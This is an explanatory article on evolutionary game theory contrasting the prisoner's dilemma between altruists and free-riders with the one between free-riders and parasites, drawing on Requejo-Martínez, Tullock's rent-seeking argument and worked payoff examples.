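# Altruists, free-riders and parasites: two prisoner's dilemmas in evolutionary game theory

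## Payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma and the passive player

Evolutionary game theory is the branch of mathematical biology that models encounters between organisms as games to work out which behaviours spread through a population. Its best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Biologists have mostly used it to model help. A cooperator gives something up to benefit its partner, and a defector takes the benefit and gives nothing back. The same ordering of payoffs can also arise when nobody helps but some individuals steal. The thieves are then the defectors, and those who leave their neighbours alone are the cooperators. An individual that does nothing is therefore a defector when the alternative is helping and a cooperator when the alternative is stealing.

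The distinction between these two situations comes from work on the tragedy of the commons, in which individuals ruin a shared resource because each gains from overusing it. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, noticed that in many biological cases the shared resource is a social good, a benefit that exists only through the members' own behaviour, rather than a pasture or fishery. Social goods can arise because individuals contribute, as when microbes build a stalk together, or because they refrain from conflict, as when plants all stay short and spend their resources on reproduction. The paper's glossary fits the second kind badly, since it defines cooperation as incurring a cost towards a collective benefit, and a plant that merely stays short incurs no such cost.

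Requejo-Martínez (2013), in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, turned the distinction into two payoff matrices. In the first, altruists, who give up some of their own payoff to help, meet passive free-riders. In the second, the same free-riders meet parasites, who give up some of their own payoff to take something from their partner. A parasite here belongs to the same population as its victim and need not be a parasite in the medical sense. Both matrices are prisoner's dilemmas and instances of one general rule.

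### Payoffs and how populations change

In classical game theory, a payoff measures how much a reasoning player values an outcome. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price instead linked payoffs to fitness, which *Mathematical Models of Cooperation* describes as essentially an individual's reproductive output over its life. A payoff is then the change in an individual's fitness caused by one interaction, so players don't need to reason or even have a brain. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) describe populations in which each member carries a type of behaviour, and types with higher payoffs become more common.

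With two types, A and B, four payoffs cover every possible meeting. Each entry below is the payoff to the row type when it meets the column type.

| | meets A | meets B |
|---|---|---|
| **A earns** | R | S |
| **B earns** | T | P |

If A is the cooperator, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, T the temptation to defect, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, earning T instead of R against a cooperator and P instead of S against a defector. But two defectors earn only P each, while two cooperators would have earned R each.

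Swapping the last two payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma gives the snowdrift game, T > R > S > P, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and either can shovel. In *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, Doebeli and Hauert (2005) give getting home a value b to each driver and shovelling a cost c, which the drivers split if both work. A lone shoveller gets b − c, which is still more than the zero each driver gets if neither shovels, so the best reply is to do the opposite of the partner. In a harmony game, cooperating always gives the higher payoff, so there is no dilemma. Requejo-Martínez writes its order as R > T > S > P, while *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) also includes R > S > T > P. The stag hunt, R > T > P > S, completes the usual set of games, and its best reply is to do the same as the partner.

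To see what each game does to a population, let x be the share of A and suppose the population is well-mixed, so that every individual is equally likely to meet every other. On average an A earns f_A = xR + (1 − x)S and a B earns f_B = xT + (1 − x)P. The replicator equation is the rule that a type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. With two types the average is x f_A + (1 − x) f_B, so A's advantage over it is (1 − x)(f_A − f_B), and the equation becomes

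dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B), where f_A − f_B = x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P).

In a prisoner's dilemma, R − T and S − P are both negative, so cooperators decline from any starting point until none remain. In a harmony game, both are positive and cooperators take over. In a snowdrift game, S − P is positive and R − T is negative, so cooperators increase when rare and decrease when common, and the population settles at a mixture. With b = 3 and c = 2, Doebeli and Hauert's payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, S = 1 and P = 0, and the mixture is half cooperators and half defectors. The equation is an idealisation because Hofbauer and Sigmund derive it for random encounters in an infinitely large population, and it contains no mutation.

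It also gives the same dynamics when a constant k is added to every payoff in the column for meetings with A, and much of the comparison between the two dilemmas will rely on this property. Each type meets A with probability x, so every type's payoff rises by kx, and so does the population average. The difference between each type's payoff and the average therefore stays the same. This holds for any column and any number of types.

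Subtracting a constant from a column of the payoff matrix leaves the dynamics unchanged, but it can remove the dilemma. In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Subtracting 3 from the column for meetings with a cooperator gives T = 2 and R = 0, with P and S unchanged. Defectors take over exactly as fast as before, but a population of defectors now earns 1 each where a population of cooperators would earn 0, so the takeover leaves the population better off. The replicator equation for two types depends only on the differences T − R and P − S, so nobody can tell from the changing shares whether R exceeds P, which is what makes the outcome a dilemma.

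### Fixed effects that add up

Requejo-Martínez derives his two dilemmas from a simple assumption about where payoffs come from. Each type has a fixed effect on its own fitness and a fixed effect on its partner's, and a player's payoff is the sum of the effects it receives. Write A_s for what an A does to itself and A_r for what it does to the recipient, and likewise B_s and B_r. The four payoffs are then

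R = A_s + A_r, S = A_s + B_r, T = B_s + A_r, P = B_s + B_r.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's story of the caps is an example of this. Bill has a blue cap but prefers red, Rose has a red cap but prefers blue, and each can keep their cap or give it to the other. A cap that is kept is worth V to its owner and nothing to the partner. A cap that is given away is worth nothing to the giver and more than V to the partner, whatever the partner does in return.

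Three subtractions show what additive payoffs allow:

T − R = B_s − A_s

P − S = B_s − A_s

R − P = (A_s + A_r) − (B_s + B_r)

A prisoner's dilemma with A as the cooperator requires all three differences to be positive. The first two are the same quantity, so two conditions remain. *A against B is a prisoner's dilemma, with A the cooperator, exactly when B_s > A_s and A_s + A_r > B_s + B_r.* The first condition means that B does more for itself than A does, and the second means that A does more for the pair in total. Bill and Rose satisfy both conditions, with the keeper as B and the giver as A.

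Because T − R always equals P − S, defecting gains a player the same amount against a cooperator as against a defector. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) call this condition "equal gains from switching" in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, and point out that most prisoner's dilemmas fail it. The textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 fail it, since T − R is 2 and P − S is 1. A snowdrift game needs T − R to be positive and P − S negative, and a stag hunt needs the reverse, so neither is possible when the two are equal. Only the boundary case A_s = B_s remains, where T = R and P = S, so both types earn the same and neither spreads. The snowdrift story breaks the assumption that an act has a fixed effect on the one who does it, because a driver who shovels does all the work beside a loafer but half of it beside another shoveller.

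Requejo-Martínez's result bears on a long-running dispute over whether the prisoner's dilemma or the snowdrift game better describes cooperation in nature. Biologists can seldom measure all four payoffs well enough to settle it. The result lets them investigate instead whether the effects add, which may be easier. It cannot settle the dispute on its own, because it assumes additivity, and the effects may not add in many organisms.

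Under additive payoffs the replicator equation shrinks to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(A_s − B_s).

The effects on partners, A_r and B_r, cancel out because everyone in a well-mixed population meets the same mixture of helpers and harmers, and so receives the same from others. Only a type's effect on itself can give it an advantage. Helping others gives helpers no advantage unless they meet each other more often than they would by chance, which biologists call assortment.

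All of this also holds for more than two types. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) defines an additive game, for any number of strategies, as one in which each payoff is the sum of a component from the player and a component from the partner. The rule for a prisoner's dilemma then applies to any pair of strategies.

### Four kinds of behaviour around a passive type

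Two numbers describe each type, so all the types can be plotted on a plane, with the effect on self on the horizontal axis and the effect on the partner on the vertical axis. Requejo-Martínez puts the free-rider at the centre. It has no effect on itself or others and is affected only by what the other player does. The signs of the two effects sort other behaviours into four classes, a scheme that *War and peace*, a review of social behaviour in infections, traces to the biologist William Hamilton.

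| | Partner gains | Partner loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfish harm |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

Under the rule for additive payoffs, two of the four classes play a harmony game with the free-rider, and the other two can be in a prisoner's dilemma with it. A mutually beneficial type does more for itself and for the pair than the free-rider does, so it takes over and everyone gains. This is a harmony game. A spiteful type does worse on both counts and disappears, which is also a harmony game, but with the free-rider as the cooperator. An altruist does less for itself than the free-rider does, and if its partner gains more than the altruist loses, the encounter is a prisoner's dilemma in which the free-rider defects. A type that harms others for gain does more for itself than the free-rider does, and if its victim loses more than it gains, the encounter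 is a prisoner's dilemma in which the free-rider cooperates.

An altruist that gives up 3 to provide 1 loses out to free-riders, and the population is better off without it. A thief that gains 3 while its victim loses 1 takes over, and the average payoff rises. Neither case is a prisoner's dilemma or a harmony game, although Requejo-Martínez writes that any two behaviours in the diagram produce one or the other. His claim holds only under his prior requirement that a player facing the cooperator always earn more than a player facing the defector.

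He also insists that selfishness and cooperativeness are separate scales, the first for an act's effect on the actor and the second for its effect on the partner. A mutually beneficial act is therefore both selfish and cooperative. He counts an act as cooperative as long as it does not reduce the recipient's fitness, so peace is something individuals provide for one another. The free-rider just qualifies as cooperative under this definition, but not under a slightly stricter one he also cites, which requires the partner to gain.

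The signs depend on which consequences one counts. In a population that cannot grow, every extra surviving offspring displaces another, so any act that helps some individuals harms others by the same total amount. Krupp, in *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)* (2013), shows that the four classes vanish if one adds up all of these consequences. He recovers them by counting only the primary effects, those on the actor and on the individuals it directly deals with, and excluding later changes in competition. He defends this choice by arguing that adaptations fit the direct encounter. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases molecules that gather iron for its neighbours and also toxins that kill them, and a method that treats the two alike is of little use. The payoffs in the two dilemmas are primary effects.

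Whether an act counts as altruism also depends on the period over which payoffs are counted. Helping someone who will later return the favour is altruism over one encounter but mutual benefit over a lifetime. Requejo-Martínez attributes an old dispute about whether reciprocal altruism should be called altruism to people counting payoffs over different periods.

### Where to put zero

Suppose that two altruists meet, one who pays 2 to give 5 and one who pays 1 to give 3. The payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the less generous altruist is the defector, even though everyone it meets is better off for having met it. Requejo-Martínez draws from such cases what he calls the paradox of goodness: the most cooperative and least selfish type in a population faces a prisoner's dilemma with everyone else, however kind the others are. (Strictly, this again requires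 its extra help to be worth more than the extra cost.)

If the less generous altruist's behaviour is counted as zero instead, the other altruist gives up 1 more to give 2 more. All four payoffs fall by 2, to 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the game becomes one of an altruist against a free-rider, although neither organism has changed what it does. Moving the zero point can turn an altruist into a free-rider, or a free-rider into a parasite, but it can never turn a prisoner's dilemma into another game, because the rule for additive payoffs contains only comparisons between A and B.

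Cooperation is therefore always relative to an alternative. In a passage that Requejo-Martínez quotes, James Bull and William Rice wrote in 1991 that calling a type cooperative need only mean that it is "more co-operative than some feasible alternative", and that the choice of a null point is "somewhat subjective". Rankin and colleagues say much the same about selfishness. To measure the damage from competition, they favour a comparison with a group whose members all share the same interests. This is a demanding standard, and it differs from passivity.

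The choice is not wholly arbitrary. If an organism can abstain, making nothing and taking nothing, its behaviour is a natural zero, because two such individuals don't change each other's fitness. But if all members of a population are reproducing and competing for the same space, no one is passive, and an individual that breeds less than the rest is in effect an altruist. For such cases, Requejo-Martínez suggests using either an arbitrary constant or the population's average fitness as the reference point. The average suits the replicator equation, which already compares each type with it, but it shifts as the population changes, so an individual could start life as an altruist and end it as a parasite without changing its behaviour.

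## Altruists against free-riders

Some vervet monkeys call out when they see a predator. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains, a caller draws attention to itself, while a silent monkey benefits from others' calls without taking that risk. In a two-player model, the caller is an altruist that incurs a cost c_a to give its partner a benefit b_a, and the silent monkey is a free-rider.

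### The payoffs

Two altruists each receive b_a and pay c_a, so R = b_a − c_a. An altruist that meets a free-rider pays c_a and gets nothing back, so S = −c_a. The free-rider in that pair receives b_a and pays nothing, so T = b_a. Two free-riders leave each other's fitness as it was, so P = 0. With b_a = 3 and c_a = 1, the payoffs are:

| | meets an altruist | meets a free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist earns** | b_a − c_a = 2 | −c_a = −1 |
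| **Free-rider earns** | b_a = 3 | 0 |

An altruist that earns −1 can expect one fewer offspring than it would otherwise have had. Theorists often call this interaction the donation game, and Doebeli and Hauert use it as their standard prisoner's dilemma. By the rule for additive payoffs, it is a prisoner's dilemma exactly when *b_a > c_a > 0*. Free-riding is tempting because c_a is above zero, so a player that stops helping saves c_a whoever its partner is. Because b_a exceeds c_a, two altruists do better than two free-riders, and in the example the altruists earn 2 each while the free-riders earn nothing.

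As Requejo-Martínez points out, the altruist's loss comes from its own behaviour, not from the free-rider, and helping another altruist would reduce its payoff by the same amount. With a free-rider, the altruist only misses the benefit of 3 that another altruist would have given it.

Each altruist adds b_a − c_a to the total payoff of its pair, so no mixture of the two types can do better on average than a population of altruists. Not every prisoner's dilemma has this property. If T = 10, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 5, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. Some definitions rule out such games by requiring R to be at least the average of T and S, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Anatol Rapoport, Albert Chammah and Robert Axelrod. The donation game always meets this condition, because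 its average of T and S is half of R.

### How altruists disappear

In a well-mixed population with a share x of altruists, altruists always earn c_a less than free-riders, so the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = −c_a x(1 − x).

A population consisting only of altruists would stay as it is, but altruists decline in any population with even one free-rider. Richard Dawkins called this problem "subversion from within".

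The average payoff is x(b_a − c_a), so it falls along with the share of altruists. With b_a = 3 and c_a = 1:

| Share of altruists | Altruists earn | Free-riders earn | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10% | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Free-riders always earn exactly 1 more than altruists, but as they spread, they replace the altruists they depend on. When free-riders make up nine-tenths of the population, they earn 0.3, much less than altruists earned when altruists made up nine-tenths.

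Raising the benefit b_a from 3 to 100 would not slow the decline and would only increase what the population loses. Hamilton's rule is the best-known statement of how much assortment altruists need to persist.

### Help that costs too much and help that pays

The altruist that gives up 3 to provide 1 does not meet the requirement that b_a exceed c_a. Its payoffs are R = −2 and S = −3, and the free-rider's are T = 1 and P = 0. Because the cost is now 3, free-riders replace altruists three times as fast as in the earlier example, but the average payoff rises from −2 to 0 as they do.

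If help costs nothing, T equals R and P equals S, and neither type has an advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a game a weak prisoner's dilemma if exactly one of these pairs is tied. The game between an altruist and a free-rider is never one, because T − R and P − S both equal c_a.

Helping can also benefit the helper, in which case c_a is negative and the game is a harmony game. An animal that joins a herd lowers its own risk from predators and incidentally lowers the risk to the others, so it has no reason to cheat by staying out. The behaviour spreads through its effect on the actor, so it evolves the same way even if the recipients belong to another species.

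### Weak altruism

Some helpers recover part of their cost because they share in what they make. *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (Fletcher and Doebeli, 2009) models groups in which each cooperator bears a cost to produce a good, and every member, including the producer, takes an equal share. Producing the good is strong altruism if the producer's share is worth less than the cost. It is weak altruism if the share is worth more than the cost and the other members together gain more than the producer does. The biologist David Sloan Wilson introduced the distinction.

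Suppose one member of a pair makes a good worth 6, and each partner gets 3. If the good costs 4 to make, the maker loses 1 and its partner gains 3. This is the same donation game as before, where c_a = 1 is the maker's cost minus its share of the good. If the good costs only 2, the maker gains 1 and its partner still gains 3. The payoffs become R = 4, T = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, which is a harmony game. Helping now earns 1 more than free-riding, whatever the partner does.

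The public goods game, which economists use to study cooperation in groups, has the same structure. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries* (Hauert and Szabó, 2003) describes a version in which four players receive $10 each and may put it into a pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. A player who puts in $10 gets $5 back and gives $5 to each of the other three. The paper shows that such a game gives the same payoffs as playing a donation game with every other member of the group. The game is a dilemma as long as the experimenter multiplies the pool by more than 1 and less than the number of players. Above that number, each dollar returns more than a dollar to the player who put it in.

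The same act can therefore be weak altruism in a small group and strong altruism in a large one. Suppose an altruist gives up 2 units of payoff to produce a good worth 6, which the group shares equally. The altruist gains overall in a pair, where its share is worth 3, but loses overall in a group of four, where its share is worth 1.5.

A free-rider paired with a weak altruist earns 3 while the altruist earns 1, but the free-rider would have earned 4 by helping. Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, defines a social dilemma by two conditions: groups of cooperators outperform groups of defectors, and defectors outperform cooperators in every mixed group. Weak altruism meets both. Yet Hauert describes the dilemma as "completely relaxed" when helpers recover their costs, as weak altruists do, because the defectors could do even better by helping. His two conditions are therefore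 too broad to identify the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player must earn more by defecting than by cooperating with the same partner, not just more than the partner earns.

Weak altruists spread in a well-mixed population even though they earn less than any free-rider they are paired with. When half the population helps, helpers average 2.5 and free-riders 1.5, because pairs of helpers earn 4 each and pairs of free-riders earn nothing. Wilson treats each pair as a small group and concludes that weak altruism spreads through selection between groups. His critics compare a helper with a free-rider that has the same partner, and by that comparison helping is better for the individual.

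Fletcher and Doebeli think that the distinction between weak and strong altruism matters less than whom helpers interact with. If every group contained exactly one helper, helpers would do worse than free-riders however large their own share of the benefit, since the free-riders in their group would receive the same share without helping. In the example, a helper paired with a free-rider gets 1 and the free-rider gets 3. Rosas (2010), in *Beyond inclusive fitness?*, replies that this approach, which counts weak altruism as genuine altruism, implies a new concept of altruism. Fletcher and Doebeli are right that a harmony game guarantees the spread of helping only when partners meet at random, but weak altruism is still not a prisoner's dilemma, because R exceeds T.

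Weak altruism is also easy to confuse with the snowdrift game, and *High cost enhances cooperation through the interplay between evolution and self-organisation* uses both names for the same situation. A lone shoveller benefits overall, as a weak altruist would, but the games differ in what a second helper adds, since a second shoveller does not clear a second road. Suppose the second good in the pair above is worth only half as much as the first. Two helpers then earn 2.5 each instead of 4, less than the 3 that a free-rider earns beside one helper. This is a snowdrift game, and the population settles at two-thirds helpers. If the second good is worth as much as the first, the payoffs add and helpers take over the whole population.

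### A dilemma between two altruists

A prisoner's dilemma does not need a free-rider. When a generous altruist that pays 2 to give 5 met a thrifty one that pays 1 to give 3, the thrifty altruist was the defector. In general, if the generous type pays c_1 to give b_1 and the thrifty type pays c_2 to give b_2, they are in a prisoner's dilemma exactly when

c_1 > c_2 and b_1 − c_1 > b_2 − c_2.

The generous altruist must give up more and create more net benefit, 3 in the example against the thrifty altruist's 2. Requejo-Martínez uses this result to correct what he considers a widespread belief that a prisoner's dilemma always sets altruists against non-altruists. A biologist who finds the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in some organism can't conclude that the defectors contribute nothing.

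Altruism can therefore disappear in stages. In a population of generous altruists, each individual earns 3. If a thrifty type arises by mutation, it takes over and everyone earns 2. If a free-rider then arises, it takes over and everyone earns 0. Each newcomer spreads because it gives up less than the residents, even though the population ends up worse off.

### The paradox of goodness

In Requejo-Martínez's paradox of goodness, the most cooperative and least selfish type faces a prisoner's dilemma with everyone else. This is meant to hold even if the others play harmony games among themselves.

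For example, a mutually beneficial type that gains 2 for itself and gives 2 to its partner takes over from free-riders, and everyone then earns 4. Requejo-Martínez compares such cases to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since individuals raise the common good by doing what is best for themselves. An altruist that gives up 1 to give its partner 6 would earn 5 when paired with another altruist, more than the residents earn. But a lone altruist among the residents earns only 1, because it gives up 1 and receives 2, while the residents earn 4 from each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 8, R = 5, P = 4 and S = 1, and the mutually beneficial type is now the defector. Selection therefore raises everyone's payoff to 4 but then prevents altruists from raising it to 5.

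Whether this must happen to the most cooperative and least selfish type depends on what "more cooperative" means. Requejo-Martínez first defines it in words, calling A more cooperative than B if a recipient benefits more from meeting A. With additive payoffs, this means only that A_r > B_r. Less selfish means that A_s < B_s, which guarantees that defecting gives the higher payoff. Neither comparison guarantees that two A's do better than two B's.

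A wasteful altruist that loses 3 to give 4 illustrates the gap. It is more cooperative and less selfish than the thrifty altruist, which loses 1 to give 3. If these are the only types present, the wasteful altruist fits the description in the paradox. But the payoffs are T = 3, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, so the thrifty altruist takes over. The average payoff then rises from 1 to 2, because the wasteful altruist was losing 2 more than the thrifty one to give only 1 more.

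Requejo-Martínez's formula for the same definition is stricter than his wording. It requires that a player facing the cooperator always earn more than a player facing the defector. This includes R > P, the condition that the wasteful altruist fails. The paradox follows from the formula only because the formula includes the net benefit, which the verbal definition leaves out.

The formula also does not rank some types against each other. Under it, neither the wasteful altruist nor the thrifty one is more cooperative, so a population of these two has no most cooperative type and the paradox does not apply. The paradox also does not apply when the most helpful type is not the least selfish. For example, if the mutually beneficial type gave 10 instead of 2, it would do more than the altruist for both itself and its partner, and the two would play a harmony game.

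With additive payoffs, *a type is the cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma with every other type if and only if it does the least for itself and creates the largest total benefit.* Such a type must also help others the most, because its total benefit is the largest even though it does the least for itself. Doing the least for itself is enough to make it lose in a well-mixed population. The total benefit determines whether the others are worse off after this type disappears.

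## Free-riders against parasites

Suppose most gulls in a flock eat the fish they catch, but a few chase their neighbours and snatch theirs. In Requejo-Martínez's terms, the thieves are parasites and the other birds are free-riders, an odd name here because no gull provides a benefit to others. A parasite incurs a cost c_p, such as the effort of a chase, to take an amount b_p from its partner. The free-rider is the cooperator in this game, although it does nothing, just as it did among altruists.

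### The payoffs

Two free-riders leave each other's fitness as it was, so R = 0. A free-rider that meets a parasite loses what the parasite takes, so S = −b_p. The parasite gains that amount and pays for the theft, so T = b_p − c_p. When two parasites meet, each takes b_p from the other, so the thefts cancel and each is left with only the cost of its own. P is therefore −c_p. Two gulls that steal a fish from each other have as many fish as before, and both are tired. With b_p = 3 and c_p = 1, the payoffs are:

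| | meets a free-rider | meets a parasite |
|---|---|---|
| **Free-rider earns** | 0 | −b_p = −3 |
| **Parasite earns** | b_p − c_p = 2 | −c_p = −1 |

A parasite changes its own payoff by b_p − c_p and its partner's by −b_p, while a free-rider changes neither. By the rule for additive payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma exactly when the parasite does more for itself than the free-rider does and the free-rider does more for the pair. The first condition is b_p − c_p > 0. The second is 0 > −c_p, because the parasite's two effects sum to −c_p. Together, these conditions give *b_p > c_p > 0*.

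The condition b_p > c_p > 0 has the same form as the condition for altruists, b_a > c_a > 0, but the two inequalities swap roles. Between altruists and free-riders, defecting is tempting because c_a > 0, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection because b_a > c_a. Between free-riders and parasites, defecting is tempting because theft yields more than it costs (b_p > c_p), and mutual restraint is better than mutual theft because two thieves waste their effort (c_p > 0). The roles swap because the active type bears the cost in both games, but it is the cooperator in the first and the defector in the second.

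A gull that gives up 4 to take 3 from its victim loses 1 overall, so it is spiteful rather than parasitic. Its game with the free-rider is a harmony game.

*Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations* (Requejo and Camacho, 2012) uses the same matrix in a model where organisms collect resources from their surroundings and meet in pairs. A defector spends some resources to steal from its partner, and any organism whose stock passes a threshold splits in two. The threshold is the same for everyone, so a stolen unit brings the thief closer to reproducing by the same amount that it sets the victim back. This justifies using a single number, b_p, for both the thief's gain and the victim's loss. The matrix also assumes that the victim always has b_p to lose, which is false when victims run short of resources.

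### What theft costs a population

Let x be the share of free-riders in a well-mixed population. Parasites always earn b_p − c_p more than free-riders, so the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = −(b_p − c_p) x(1 − x).

With b_p = 3 and c_p = 1, the payoffs change as follows while parasites spread:

| Share of free-riders | Free-riders earn | Parasites earn | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
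| 90% | −0.3 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| 50% | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10% | −2.7 | −0.7 | −0.9 |

Once free-riders make up less than a third of the population, even the parasites earn less than they would if nobody stole. They still have no reason to stop stealing. When free-riders are a tenth of the population, a parasite earns −0.7 but would earn −2.7 if it stopped.

The average payoff is −(1 − x)c_p, which does not depend on b_p, the amount taken. A parasite gains exactly what its victim loses, so theft does not change the total payoff. The population loses only what the parasites spend on taking. If b_p rose from 3 to 100, parasites would spread about fifty times as fast, but each individual would still end up with a payoff of −1.

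For a given amount taken, a higher cost of stealing slows the spread of parasites but leaves the population much worse off, and the damage is greatest when parasites barely gain from stealing. If parasites had to spend 2.9 to take 3, they would gain only 0.1 and would spread twenty times more slowly than at a cost of 1. But they would still take over, and everyone would then earn −2.9.

### Tullock on theft

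Economists had already made this argument about people. In the mid-twentieth century, they usually treated a monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from customers to owners, and counted only the sales prevented by the higher price as a loss to society. Two studies of the United States estimated that loss at 0.07% and 0.01% of national product, which seemed far too small to economists who had long denounced monopoly.

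Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls how he explained the small figures in a 1967 article. Firms spend money to obtain and protect a monopoly, and this spending uses up much of the profit. In his example, a firm invests $99 to drive out its competitors and then earns a monopoly profit of $100. The firm gains only $1, but its customers lose $100. In the matrix, the firm is a parasite with b_p = 100 and c_p = 99.

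Tullock was mainly interested in firms that seek government protection, a practice economists now call rent-seeking. He included a section on theft because thieves and their victims also typically both invest, the thief in stealing and the victim in preventing it. The *American Economic Review* rejected the article as wrong, and its referee advised him to remove the section on theft before trying another journal. The journal that eventually published the article added "Theft" to the title.

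Cowen and Tabarrok, in *The Opportunity Costs of Rent Seeking*, write the argument as a sum. The victim loses C. The thief gains C but gives up L, the value of the time and tools used in the burglary. The cost to society is C − C + L = L. The same cancellation occurs in the matrix, where b_p corresponds to C and c_p to L.

They then assume perfect competition, which is not part of the matrix. People keep becoming thieves until theft pays no better than other work, so L rises to equal C, and the value of stolen goods measures the waste. In the example with b_p = 3 and c_p = 1, parasites waste only a third of what they take. Competition never removes their advantage, because each partner has 3 to lose no matter how many parasites there are. So a biologist who knows how much a parasite takes still has to measure how much it spends.

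The cost is also easy to count twice. Tullock argued in 1989 that theft costs society both the resources the thief uses and whatever he would have produced in an honest job, such as plumbing. Cowen and Tabarrok reply that if one thief became a plumber, he would gain the income from plumbing but lose an equal income from theft, so society would gain only the resources he no longer wastes. If many thieves became plumbers, plumbing would get cheaper and customers would gain as well. c_p can be double-counted in the same way. A parasite's payoff is measured against that of a passive individual, so c_p already includes any offspring the parasite could have raised in the time it spent stealing.

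The matrix has no separate term for the effort a victim puts into defending itself. If a gull struggles only when another bird attacks it, that effort can be counted as part of its loss. But a gull that keeps watch all day uses energy even when its neighbours are harmless, so it is no longer passive and its payoff among its own kind is no longer zero.

### Free theft and waste

If taking costs nothing, the payoffs with b_p = 3 are T = 3, R = 0, P = 0 and S = −3. Parasites still take over, faster than before, but a population of parasites earns the same as a population of free-riders. Taking is then a pure transfer, and the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because that requires R to be greater than P and here they are equal.

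Rankin and colleagues make the same point about plants. If one plant takes all the light from another and then produces as much as both would have together, the loser suffers but nothing is lost overall. They call it a "tragedy" only when competing uses up something the plants could have spent on reproduction. Tullock (1971), in *The Cost of Transfers*, doubts that transfers between people often happen without such losses. Wherever a transfer is likely, he expects people to spend resources on getting or preventing it, and he applies this to charity, bargaining and war as well as theft.

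But the victim may lose more than the thief gains even when the thief spends nothing. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, imagines a burglar who takes three radios from a house and drops one on the way out. He also notes that stolen goods may be worth less to the thief than to their owner. Usher (1987) lists the destruction of goods during a theft as a separate social cost, alongside the thief's labour, the victim's defensive labour and deadweight loss.

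To allow for such waste, let g be what the taker gains after paying its costs, and let h be what the victim loses. The payoffs become T = g, R = 0, P = g − h and S = −h. They form a prisoner's dilemma exactly when

h > g > 0.

Theft benefits the thief because g > 0, and mutual restraint is better than mutual theft because h > g. The original matrix is the case where h = b_p and g = b_p − c_p, so they differ by c_p, the cost of taking.

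If each of Posner's radios is worth 1 and the burglary costs nothing, the burglar gains 2 and the household loses 3. The payoffs are T = 2, R = 0, P = −1 and S = −3, the same as for a parasite that spends 1 to take 3. The four payoffs alone therefore don't show whether the loss comes from the thief's effort or from broken goods. The course of the takeover doesn't show this either, because its speed depends only on g and the damage only on h − g.

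An attacker doesn't have to take anything from its victim. Rankin and colleagues describe bacteria that release bacteriocins, toxins that kill other members of their species. The social good is an environment without these toxins, and it disappears when all the bacteria make them. The bacterium that releases the toxin also dies, but its immune clonemates benefit, so g makes more sense as the gain to a clone than to a single cell.

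A parasite's gain g can also exceed its victim's loss h. Suppose that a hungry thief spends 1 to take food worth 5 to itself but only 3 to its well-fed victim. Then g = 4 and h = 3. If these effects were fixed, parasites would take over and raise the average payoff from 0 to 1, so this would not be a prisoner's dilemma. But in a population of parasites every individual is both thief and victim, and it can't always be hungry when it steals and well fed when others steal from it. The assumption of fixed effects is hard to believe here, as it is in fights where each side's injuries depend on what both sides do.

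### A dilemma between two parasites

Just as two altruists can be in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, so can two parasites. Suppose that a mild parasite spends c_1 to take b_1 and a harsh one spends c_2 to take b_2. Two mild parasites earn −c_1 each and two harsh ones earn −c_2 each. The two types are in a prisoner's dilemma, with the mild parasite as the cooperator, exactly when

c_2 > c_1 and b_2 − c_2 > b_1 − c_1.

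For the game to be a prisoner's dilemma, the harsh parasite must spend more on taking than the mild one and still have a larger net gain from it. For example, suppose the mild parasite spends 1 to take 3 and the harsh one spends 2 to take 6. When they meet, the harsh parasite earns T = 1 and the mild one earns S = −4. Two mild parasites earn R = −1 each, and two harsh ones earn P = −2 each.

Adding 1 to all four payoffs gives 2, 0, −1 and −3, the payoffs in the game between a free-rider and a parasite. The mild parasite corresponds to the free-rider. In Requejo-Martínez's terms, it is a cooperator relative to the harsh parasite, because any partner would rather meet it, but it is not an absolute cooperator, because it leaves its partners worse off than a passive individual would.

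Theft can therefore escalate in stages. Free-riders earn 0 each. If mild parasites replace them, everyone earns −1, and if harsh parasites then take over, everyone earns −2. However, a parasite that takes more does not always spread, and when one does spread, the population may benefit. The table shows what would happen if different newcomers arose among the mild parasites.

| Newcomer takes | Newcomer spends | Newcomer keeps | Result |
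|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | It takes over, and the average falls from −1 to −2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | It disappears, because mild parasites keep 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | It takes over, and the average rises from −1 to −0.5 |

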